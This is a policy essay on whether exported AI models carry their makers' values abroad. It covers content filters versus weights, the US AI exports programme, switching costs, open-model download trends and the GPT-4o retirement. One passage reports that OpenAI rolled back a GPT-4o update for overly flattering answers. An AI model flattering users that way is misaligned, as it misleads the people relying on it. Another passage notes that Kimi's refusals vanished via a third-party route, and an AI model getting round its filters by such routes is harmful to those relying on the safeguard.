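# Does early global deployment lock in the values of exported AI systems?

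## What is exported with a model, and what lock-in would mean

Most countries that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, import them. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the strongest models, and ministries, banks, schools and software firms elsewhere build on them. Some officials and executives argue that the country whose models spread first will keep the markets it wins, and that its rules and values will stay there along with the software. These claims are separate because a product can stay in use for decades while the importing country rewrites the rules inside it, and a rule can outlive the product that introduced it.

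Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (2025), in *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development*, announced that Diia.AI, the assistant on the government's Diia portal, ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and could advise citizens on more than 200 public services. The assistant is unlikely to be using the same model ten years later. Google released 2.0 Flash in February 2025 and set its retirement for 1 June 2026, after which it would no longer answer requests (Google Cloud, *Model versions*). Google's influence might remain through a later Gemini model that follows Google's rules on what to refuse, through officials' habits, or through a clause in a procurement law drafted with Gemini in mind.

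The ministry's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, told Reuters that Gemini is an "interim" solution and that "the model is essentially a commodity" (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026, *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*). Ukraine wants models it can run on its own servers, and it strips personal data from queries before sending them to Gemini. It is also building a national model with the telecoms company Kyivstar, but that model is based on Gemma, which Google also makes. Ukraine could therefore stop using Gemini and still start from a model that Google trained.

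### Where a supplier's values sit

"Values" is too broad a word to test anything with. Three things travel under it, and they sit in different places.

A *content policy* is the set of rules on what a model will say, refuse or leave out. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) gives an example from tests of models on company annual reports. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the model Kimi K2.6, rejected 20 plain financial questions as "high risk" when they were sent through its own service. Eight concerned the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Kimi answered all 20 when they were then sent to the same Moonshot backend through a third-party intermediary. The restriction was therefore in a *filter*, a separate check on one access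 route, and did not affect customers who used the other route.

Other restrictions are in the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a restriction in the provider's serving software affects only that provider's service, while one in the weights is present in every copy of the model. The study tested ten models and found that the Chinese-made ones refused otherwise identical political requests more often when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional place. The gap appeared even among models whose weights anyone can download, which suggests that some of it comes from the weights, although the experiments could not separate the effects of the weights from those of the serving software.

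*Alignment choices* are the developer's decisions in training about whose instructions a model follows, how it weighs conflicting aims and which values it shows. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such choice, a "chain of command" that ranks the company's own rules first, the instructions of developers who build on the model second, and the instructions of users third. Some of the company's rules are hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, so a user who wants help making a bomb should not get it. Others are defaults that can be overridden, so a user who asks for a roast should generally get one despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. When a ministry builds an assistant on such a model, it ranks as the developer and citizens rank as users. A company abroad has therefore already decided whose instructions take priority if the ministry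 and a citizen want different things.

Training puts most of this into the weights. A ministry can add to it through *system instructions*, text that the operator places before every conversation, but only as far as the ranking allows. The values a model shows are harder to trace to a decision. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that the portrayals differed by the region the model came from, and also among American models. Some of these differences may be deliberate and some may come from the text each developer trained on, but the effect on the importer is the same.

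*Governance norms* are the laws, standards and institutional habits that decide how AI is supplied, checked and used. China, for instance, requires generative AI services to register with the Cyberspace Administration before public launch, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. That requirement is in Chinese law, not in a model's weights, so it would reach another country only if that country copied it or accepted something like it in a contract. Importing countries also have their own laws. Belgium's federal government barred the Chinese system DeepSeek from its offices in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system*. A ban is a crude measure, but it works even on a system the importer cannot alter.

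### Four routes abroad

Here the *exporter* is the country or firm that supplies an AI system, and the *importer* is the country or organisation that adopts it. How much the importer can change the model depends on how the exporter delivers it.

| Route | Who can retrain the weights | Who sets instructions and filters | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Supplier | Supplier, with some room for user preferences | Supplier |
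| Paid access to a closed model | Supplier; some suppliers let customers tune it on their platform | Supplier sets the fixed rules, customer adds its own | Supplier |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Importer | Importer | Importer, for its own copies |
| Bundle of chips, cloud and model | Depends on the model inside | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

A *closed model* runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses. An importer who wants more than system instructions can achieve has to ask the supplier, which decides how far to go. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets limits for its consumer products on *localisation*, meaning a change to a product's language, content or rules for one country. Under this policy, localisation may affect language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and where local law forces an omission,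 the user will see a notice of what kind of information is missing and why. The company's first pilot is a ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

On the day that statement appeared, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was fine-tuning a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts an existing model to a new task, language or set of rules. This version would speak the local dialect and might carry local speech restrictions, and one person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts covers what it offers directly to consumers, and it is not clear whether the promise would bind a version made for a government. Either way,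 an American product would have a partly Emirati content policy, so a supplier's values can change for an important enough customer even on the closed route.

An *open-weight model* is one whose learned parameters others can download, run and alter. Altering those weights produces a *derivative model*, and Ukraine's national model, Siaivo, will be one. Kyivstar trains the model and pays for it, while the ministry coordinates experts, prepares training data and draws up the ethical framework, according to the Ukrainian business site Економічна правда (2026), in *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком*. More than 70 specialists are to judge the result on language, history and culture, ethics and law, and science, according to InternetUA (2026), in *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"*. No supplier of a closed model gives an importer that much control. But an importer also needs the capacity to change the model, and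 even Siaivo has been delayed. The partners first promised it for December 2025, then for late spring 2026, and now plan to finish a test version at the end of 2026. An importer without a company like Kyivstar may well run the downloaded model unchanged, which would leave the developer's values in place. Or it may rent the model from a hosting company, which then sets the filters.

The last route is to sell several layers of the *AI stack* together. The stack runs from chips and data centres through models to applications, and a government can buy much of it in one agreement. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI offers governments data centres in their own countries and a customised ChatGPT, and it planned to start with ten projects. The United States has made exporting the full American stack a national policy (Munga, 2026, *China and the United States Are Running Different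 AI Races in Africa*).

### When a user stays

A *switching cost* is everything a user must spend or give up to move from one supplier or technology to another. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces it to any investment that is specific to the current seller and that the buyer would have to make again for a new one. For a ministry, such investments might include instructions that staff wrote and tested around one model's quirks, connections to databases, a security approval, and training for the people who handle the assistant's failures.

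A *network effect* is a rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. Direct effects look weak for language models, since a clerk in Kyiv gains nothing when a clerk in Nairobi queries the same model. Indirect effects are more plausible, because a widely used model attracts tools, derivative models and engineers who know how to work with it. Where these effects are strong, early buyers' choices constrain later buyers, and each user might prefer to leave but not alone. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) calls this problem "collective switching costs". *Multi-homing*, the use of several competing suppliers at once, weakens both network effects and switching costs, since a ministry that already sends some queries to a second supplier has done much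 of the work of moving. Using Gemini alongside Gemma would be a poor example, because the same company makes both.

*Lock-in* is a state in which users stay with a technology because leaving costs more than the alternative would gain them. It is a matter of degree, and Farrell and Klemperer themselves remark that it is "seldom absolute". The comparison needs discounting, because the cost falls now and the gain arrives over years. If moving costs C and then saves s a year for T years, and r is the discount rate, the user moves when

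s/(1 + r) + s/(1 + r)² + … + s/(1 + r)^T > C

and stays when the left side is smaller.

Suppose a ministry would spend 400,000 to switch models and then save 150,000 a year, with a discount rate of 5%. The first year's saving is worth about 142,900 today, the second year's 136,100 and the third's 129,600. Over three years the savings total about 408,500, slightly more than the cost of switching, so the ministry switches. Over two years they total about 279,000, so it stays. The two cases differ only in how far ahead the ministry looks. If it looks two years ahead, it is locked in, and would switch only if doing so saved at least about 215,000 a year.

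Two features of AI models change this calculation. First, suppliers retire closed models quickly, and Google tells customers to test every critical function again when they upgrade. Suppose that work costs our ministry 150,000 even if it stays with its supplier. Leaving then costs only 250,000 more than staying, so the two-year gain of 279,000 is enough to justify it. Second, s can include benefits other than money. Kyslyi told Marchandon and Lo Nostro that Ukraine's preference for its own servers grew stronger after the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to cut access to its powerful models. If a ministry values freedom from that risk at 70,000 a year, its s rises to 220,000, and it again moves within the two-year horizon. Officials' dislike of a foreign content policy also adds to s, but the total gain must still exceed the cost of leaving.

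Staying can also be the right decision. *Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of it. In the first and mildest, an early choice has lasting effects, but no better choice was available. In the second, the choice turns out to be regrettable, but nobody could have known that at the time. They see a real failure only in the third, where people could have recognised and taken a feasible better option. By this standard, a ministry that stays because moving would cost more than it gains is making no error, even if it would choose differently starting afresh.

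### The links in the chain

None of this yet concerns values. *Value lock-in* is the lasting hold of an exported model's content policy, alignment choices or governance norms in the importing country, and it requires a longer chain:

1. An early lead in adoption lasts.
2. The model is costly to replace, so that users stay when a better or cheaper one appears.
3. The supplier's values survive whatever the importer does to adapt the model.
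4. Or else the model's influence, or the rules that came with it, persist after the model has gone.

The first two links are easy to confuse. A supplier can lead for ten years simply because its product is the best each year, and in that case its customers would leave as soon as it fell behind. The lead is lock-in only if the second link also holds. The third can fail while the first two hold, as it would if the Emirates kept ChatGPT for a generation but under their own speech rules. The fourth can hold even if the others fail, since a country might abandon a model within two years but keep the licensing law it wrote on the supplier's advice.

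People hold three views of this chain. Advocates of early deployment abroad hold that every step is sound. A second camp denies that models are costly to replace and expects dependence to form in the cloud contracts, data and applications around them. A third holds that importing countries set the values whichever model they use, so the chain breaks at adaptation and the exporter gains at most a customer.

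## The case that the first models adopted abroad will keep their place

In May 2025, Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, told the United States Senate Commerce Committee that the United States and China are racing to spread their AI to other countries. He said the race "likely will be won by the fastest first mover" (Smith 2025, *Winning the AI Race*).

Smith's reason is the "potential network effects" of technology markets, which he says would reinforce an early lead. Developers use data centres to train and run models, other people build applications on those models, and revenue from the applications funds more data centres. Whoever starts this cycle first in a country gets the local developers and the revenue, and a later competitor has to offer enough to make up for both. His precedent is Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer whose subsidised equipment became the backbone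 of many countries' telephone networks. He expects Beijing to try the same with chips and data centres, because a country that standardises on China's AI platform "likely will continue to rely on that platform in the future".

A platform in this sense is the whole AI stack, and Smith lists DeepSeek with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the firms that supply its models. If a foreign bank ran DeepSeek's model in an American company's data centre, that would therefore be a success for American infrastructure, even though the model had Chinese content rules. Smith's testimony is about sales, reliable supply and security, and he does not argue that customers who stay with American technology also adopt American rules about what a model may say.

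The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) that countries are making "foundational technology choices now", so the United States has a narrow window in which to "lock in an enduring advantage" over Chinese exporters. It also urges American firms to adopt interoperable standards so that buyers can avoid lock-in to any one vendor. These goals are in tension, because a standard that lets a ministry swap one American model for another will usually let it switch to a Chinese one as well.

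### From markets to values

The US government's stated aim goes beyond market share. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), which commits the government to ensuring that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce who runs the resulting programme, spoke of global AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values" in an International Trade Administration announcement.

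Two other advocates explain how values would follow. In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, expects American standards to spread with American products and predicts that those standards "will determine the values and victors of the future". Matthew Rose, who heads government affairs at the data company Snowflake, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026) that "architecture carries policy". A country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI, he writes, adopts American standards for privacy, security and accountability by default. He expects the same of Chinese systems. As engineers train on Chinese tools, ministries sign maintenance contracts with Chinese vendors and switching costs rise, he argues, the governance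 assumptions in the original design "tend to persist long after the initial contract is forgotten".

Put together, these statements make a single argument with five premises.

| Premise | Concerns | Support its advocates give |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Countries are choosing their AI platforms now, and early choices will shape later ones. | Market share | CNAS asserts it |
| 2. Each adopter brings tools, applications and engineers that attract the next. | Market share | Smith's cycle of investment; the America First Policy Institute's example of Nvidia |
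| 3. Leaving becomes more expensive with time. | Market share | Smith's Huawei precedent; Rose on training, contracts and data formats |
| 4. A supplier's technology brings the supplier's rules with it. | Values | The institute's technical standards; Rose's hospitals |
| 5. Importers leave those rules in place. | Values | Rose asserts it |

A mechanism and some history support the first three premises. Nvidia illustrates the second. Researchers prefer CUDA, the company's software for programming its chips, and PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, is built on CUDA. People who use the free library therefore have a reason to buy Nvidia's hardware. If all five premises hold, each new customer adds to the exporter's sales and also makes the exporter's rules harder to replace.

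The move from the third premise to the fourth depends heavily on the word "standards". The standards that the America First Policy Institute says America can export are CUDA, PyTorch and the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to outside tools and data. These are technical conventions, and a developer can use all three to build a chatbot that praises the local president and refuses to discuss the opposition. The institute says America can also promote "open usage standards" against Chinese-style censorship, but it does not explain how a lead in programming tools would bring those about.

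Rose has the better argument because his examples concern governance norms, which can plausibly spread with equipment. Suppose a health ministry buys American diagnostic software designed for auditing. Its officials get used to having records of each decision, its regulator makes those records a legal requirement, and the next supplier has to comply, wherever it comes from. This can happen even if nobody in the ministry admires American values. However, Rose names no country where it has happened, and his example would not extend to content policy, because a ministry that likes audit records has no particular reason to keep an American company's rules on political speech.

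Smith and Rose also work for companies with a stake in the policy. Smith told the senators that Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, and asked for an end to numerical caps on exports of AI chips to countries such as Poland, Singapore and the UAE. Rose calls data infrastructure, which Snowflake sells, the "most consequential" part of an export package. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026) reports that both companies now lead consortia in the government's export programme. Their arguments may still be right, but sellers benefit when governments believe they must act soon, so the claims about timing need support from someone with no commercial stake.

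### What the American programme asks of a model

Trump's order directed the Department of Commerce to promote *full-stack packages*. Companies form a consortium under an American lead firm, the "anchor member", and apply for the government's backing. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package needs five layers:

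1. chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for those models;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

A consortium must be able to supply all five, although a buyer may take only some of them. The consortium does not need a buyer when it applies.

Commerce announced the programme's launch on 21 October 2025 (International Trade Administration, *Press Releases*). Delays and some confusion followed, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026), and applications opened only on 1 April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports that companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports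 that Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Some companies lead several consortia, so the list has only 19 anchor members. A second phase, for companies pursuing a single deal, opened for applications on 30 November and requires only the layers the deal needs.

By then the American AI Exports Program had become the American SI Exports Program, with the same five layers. On 29 September Trump had signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The new label also covers agreements outside the programme. The "SI Partnership" with Qatar allows exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*), and chips by themselves come with no content policy.

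Designation puts a package on a "menu" that American commercial diplomats show to foreign buyers. The consortium may also get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders. Designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a contract. The 33 designations in November therefore allow consortia to compete for buyers with the government's help, but they are weak evidence of how many countries will buy.

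Neither the order nor the April call sets any condition on what a model says or refuses, or on whose instructions it follows. Commerce instead requires that Americans own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to the model, and that no "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, own or control any of it. An open-weight model qualifies if an eligible American firm handles its deployment, fine-tuning and support, provided that the developer has no such ties to a country of concern. In the call, Commerce also asks consortia to describe their privacy and security measures and to work towards American cybersecurity standards.

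As an exception, Commerce may allow a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" to supply the model in a package for its own country if it finds this to be in the national interest. The American government could then be promoting American chips around a local model with local speech rules, which makes it especially clear that American sales need not spread American values. Commerce weighs each proposal against the aims of the order, so officials could in principle reject a model whose behaviour they disliked, but the published criteria do not specify which behaviour that might be.

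The order does provide for spreading governance norms, but through diplomacy over other countries' laws. It makes the secretary of state responsible for helping partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation and for analysing foreign rules that hinder American products. These efforts could succeed or fail regardless of how many American models a country buys.

### The same worry about Chinese models

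American commentators fear the same process from Chinese exports. Raleigh (2026), in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, warns that cheap Chinese models will bring dependency and censorship. CNAS lists espionage, influence and coercion among the dangers, and notes that Alibaba and Huawei already market "AI in a box" packages of chips, cloud services and trained models to buyers with less technical expertise. The America First Policy Institute argues that Beijing wants to "create an illiberal political international order" through its technology exports. That phrase comes from a 2019 work by an outside analyst, Cheney, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government intends.

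If American defaults persist because importers rarely change them, Chinese defaults should persist for the same reason. But American developers mostly sell closed models, while Chinese developers more often release open weights. An importer can keep running its copy of Alibaba's Qwen whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government decides, which weakens the third premise. Any refusals to discuss political topics that were trained into the model also stay in that copy. Chinese open models may therefore give their makers less control over customers but spread their makers' content rules further.

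Developers seem less worried about this. Munga argues that Africans who build on Chinese models are choosing what is affordable and available, and could choose otherwise if American firms offered competitive products. The makers of Sunflower, a Ugandan language model, built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work because Gemma needed less computing power, fit on phones and could handle speech.

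### Who is ahead abroad

China leads by most counts of open models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Hugging Face (2026) gives Chinese models a smaller share, 41% of the past year's downloads, but its count also includes models by individuals and by groups without a clear home country.

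A download is a request for a file, so automated software tests inflate the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds only one. The larger problem for this question is that Lambert and Brand assign each download to the country where the model's maker has its headquarters. A Qwen download in Nairobi therefore counts the same as one in Shanghai, so the figures measure how popular Chinese models are overall, but not how popular they are abroad.

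Derivative models are better evidence of dependence, because someone has put work into each one. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in August 2026, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba's own total was more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), so the number depends heavily on who counts. A running total also includes abandoned projects. Sunflower would still be counted as a Qwen derivative no matter how much of its developers' later work used Gemma.

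The monthly flow of new derivatives is more informative, and it is evidence against the claim that an early lead lasts, at least among people who build on open models. Europe made the most popular open models after ChatGPT appeared, thanks to the French company Mistral, and accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024. By February 2026 its share was 4%. Meta's Llama models gave the United States the lead in between, and then Chinese models took 70%. Lambert and Brand observe that a small advantage in performance can produce a large one in adoption, since developers tend to take the best model available. Some loyalty remains, since Llama and Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives despite few releases.

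Turnover has been even faster on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many models through one connection. Among open models there, the Chinese share of text processed rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero in a year, although zero here means only that no Meta model remained in the monthly top ten. These developers chose a service that makes switching easy. An advocate of the first-mover view could fairly reply that hospitals and ministries are different, and Hugging Face and OpenRouter have little data on them. These figures also exclude the closed models that American companies sell.

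For consumer apps, the available figures by country are Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share at the end of 2025. These were 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, according to AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, and about 43% in Russia, according to EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*. DeepSeek's use remained low in North America and Europe. Capacity reported that it was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. DeepSeek's lead in Belarus, Cuba and Russia owes much to the absence of rivals, because American services face restrictions there or people have limited access to foreign technology.

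Elsewhere, DeepSeek did well in places where Chinese phones came with it as the default chatbot. The America First Policy Institute claims that over 40% of African smartphone users default to Chinese models because Transsion, the continent's largest phone company, built them into its devices in 2025. This could be a first-mover advantage, since many people never change a default. But the figure does not show how many owners use the assistant, or how many open ChatGPT instead. Microsoft's estimates cover only one Chinese app, and Microsoft competes with DeepSeek.

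Microsoft also publishes the broadest measure, the share of working-age people who use any generative AI product. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) explains that the measure starts from data collected by the company's own software and adjusts them for each country's devices, internet access and population. The share reached 18.8% worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, at over 70%, and Singapore, at 64.3%, were far ahead of the United States, which came 21st with 33.0%. The measure does not show whose models people use, so we cannot tell from it which exporter is winning. But the contest is still at an early stage, because the average in the Global South was 16.2%, which leaves about five in six working-age people there who have yet to adopt a first model.

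## The case that models are easy to replace and dependence forms around them

In *Up the Stack* (August 2026), Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur argued that customers can swap one model for another so easily that companies will struggle to profit from models alone. They were asking how AI companies could earn back the 4 to 8 trillion dollars that the industry may invest in infrastructure by the early 2030s. Their answer also matters for exports, because a supplier that cannot keep a foreign customer with its model has to create dependence somewhere else, and they think the leading companies are already trying to do this.

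### Why the price of model output tends towards its cost

Suppliers usually charge for model output by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. Suppose two suppliers can each produce a million tokens for $2, and customers see no difference between the results. If one charges $5, the other can charge $4.90 and take all the business. The first then has a reason to charge $4.80, and the undercutting stops only near $2, the *marginal cost*, or the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two competitors are enough to wipe out the profit.

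Most industries find ways to avoid competing mainly on price. Apple, for instance, sells a brand and avoids competing on specifications that buyers can easily compare. Narayanan and Kapur think that model suppliers have unusually few ways to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform alike, public benchmarks let buyers see this, and open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of the work. Methods spread quickly between companies, so their costs per token are similar too. Data centres can serve customers almost anywhere, so suppliers can't overcharge local customers the way a railway could when it ran a town's only line. The big companies would also struggle to keep prices high by agreement, because slightly weaker models would undercut them.

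Switching suppliers is also cheap, at least for a customer that buys only model output. Its software sends text to a supplier's server and gets text back, and routing tools can send the same request to any of several suppliers. The Bertrand model omits switching costs, but they are easy to add. If switching would cost the customer the equivalent of 10 cents per million tokens, its current supplier can charge up to $2.10 before the customer gains by leaving. The switching cost therefore limits the premium a supplier can charge, and Narayanan and Kapur call that cost minimal.

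The price of Kimi K3 fits this theory less well. Moonshot AI released K3's weights, so many companies can sell the same model. Yet Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports that the hosting companies Together AI and Modal charge about the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, although hosts pay different amounts for chips. There is no evidence that Moonshot dictates the price. A shortage of computing power might explain the similar prices, and Narayanan and Kapur expect that shortage to pass. For an importer, though, the number of alternatives matters more than the price, and more than ten companies offered K3 within weeks of its release.

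The assumption most open to doubt is that no company will pull far ahead. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that one lab's models will improve themselves so fast that rivals are left far behind. But Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that leading labs already use their own models to speed up work on the next ones, so the possibility deserves more weight than Narayanan and Kapur give it. If it happened, a ministry that needed the best model would have only one supplier. However, it would stay because of the model's quality, and could switch without much trouble once a rival caught up.

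### What holds a customer above the model

Selling more tokens would not make up for thin margins. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that, at a net margin of 5%, earning back $4 trillion in five years would take $16 trillion of revenue a year. They also looked at six older industries that needed huge investments. The builders of railways, power grids, telephone networks and airlines mostly ended up with thin margins, although Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapur, blames regulation for much of this. Cloud companies did better because they made it hard for customers to leave, by charging them for moving data out, giving discounts in return for committed spending, and offering services that worked only on their own platforms.

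AI companies have a reason to copy this. They can sell products such as ChatGPT, then AI that works inside an organisation's own systems, and eventually agents that do the work of staff. Narayanan and Kapur list several "moats" that would make it harder for customers to leave such products, but doubt that all of them will hold.

Stored memory is the most obvious source of dependence. After two years, a ministry's assistant has past conversations, indexed documents, tested instructions and perhaps some fine-tuning, and none of it moves automatically when the ministry changes supplier. It is unclear whether AI companies can hold enough of this data to keep customers dependent, because most organisations keep their important data in older systems from firms like SAP and Salesforce. An AI company could instead control the agents that connect those systems, but open standards might keep that connecting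 layer simple and easy to replace.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well memory survives a change of model. They wrote 48 artificial histories, had two small open-weight models turn each one into stored memory, and then had each model answer questions using the other's memory. When the memory was a list of facts in a fixed format, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, accuracy hardly changed. When the first model had written notes in its own words, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points after a switch in one direction and fell by about 13 in the other, probably because one model wrote fuller notes. Rewriting poor notes never brought accuracy back to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. When the original records were available, the repair worked in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. The sizes of these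 effects may not carry over to large models and real offices, but the mechanism should, because nobody can recover a fact from notes that omit it. A ministry can therefore rebuild the memory if it keeps its raw records, but may not be able to if it has only its supplier's summaries.

Competitors have an interest in making switching easier. In March 2026 Google launched a tool that imports memories and chat history from other assistants into Gemini (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*), and Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* describes a copy-and-paste version. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can convert saved sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). However, Google's tool does not work for business accounts, and at launch it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, so a European ministry could not have used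 it then. Switching may be even harder for organisations that build their own agents. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) explains that each developer decides what to save and how, and that moving an agent to another framework means rewriting that logic.

AI might also do the work of switching suppliers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that agents will take over tasks such as matching data formats and testing connections. The remaining obstacles are history that the old supplier will not export and partners who refuse to move. *The Headless Firm* (2026) is more cautious about moving an organisation's official records, because a mistake can cause trouble with auditors and with every system that relies on those records.

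The network effects that advocates of early deployment count on look weak so far. Narayanan and Kapur find that OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT has failed, and that Claude has too few plugins to keep users from switching. Some rival coding agents can read the skills and plugins that developers wrote for Claude Code. The effects would be stronger if suppliers improved their models with customers' private data, since the largest supplier would then have the best product. Most companies have refused to allow this, but one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start the process.

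Contracts can hold a customer more directly, through multi-year terms, prepaid credits or spending commitments. Narayanan and Kapur expect experienced buyers to demand a way out before they sign, and competition authorities can easily spot such clauses. Narayanan and Kapur take bundling more seriously. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in office software that many governments already use, so the assistant seems to cost nothing extra and a separate supplier has trouble competing. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have their own office suites.

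### Habit, attachment and the end of GPT-4o

People can also make an AI system hard to leave. Staff who rely on an assistant may lose the skill to work without it while they learn the quirks of one product. A ministry that uses AI for advice or drafting, where quality is hard to measure, may stay with a brand it trusts, much as people stay with a lawyer.

The best-known case of attachment to a model is GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default from May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests spread under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from those first days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described work that depended on it. The posts came from only 381 accounts,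 so they cannot show how common such feelings were. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) also found attachment outside the English-speaking world, and quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

GPT-4o lasted six more months, until OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026 despite a second revolt, reported in Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026), and most use had shifted to GPT-5.2. That percentage may understate users' attachment, because OpenAI had restored the model for paying customers (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026) and the total may include people on the free plan who couldn't choose it. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to the end of March 2026 and concluded that users do not always see a newer version as a replacement for an older one.

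The protesters missed GPT-4o's warmth, which was partly an alignment choice. OpenAI had already reversed one update to the model in April 2025 because it made the answers too flattering. Most users stayed with ChatGPT while OpenAI changed its manner, although the company put some of the old warmth into later models. So attachment may help a supplier keep its customers, but with a closed model the supplier still decides which values they get. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its admirers could have kept running it.

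### Dependence below the model

Deals between AI developers and governments can include data centres, software or both. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts that software by itself is a "particularly sticky export". He thinks infrastructure is more likely to create lasting dependence because it costs the most, goes deepest into the country's systems and is the hardest to resell. He admits that it is still too early to know where switching costs will build up.

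*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about companies that write their own software with AI. It finds that dependence on infrastructure binds them less than dependence on applications, since several providers offer comparable services and a company can take its code elsewhere. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different buyers. A country that has paid for a data center cannot return it, whereas a firm that rents computing by the hour can switch providers the next month.

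Even so, the owner of those chips can choose what to run on them. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, from September 2025, compares a chip to a generator. The manufacturer is needed once and then has no say in what the generator powers, whereas an electricity company controls supply and price every day. The article was a reply to officials who hoped that selling Nvidia chips would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. It points out that Anthropic moved most of its computing from Nvidia to Amazon and Google chips, and that Google trains Gemini on its own chips. If American labs could leave Nvidia without any political pressure, Chinese labs with government backing probably can too.

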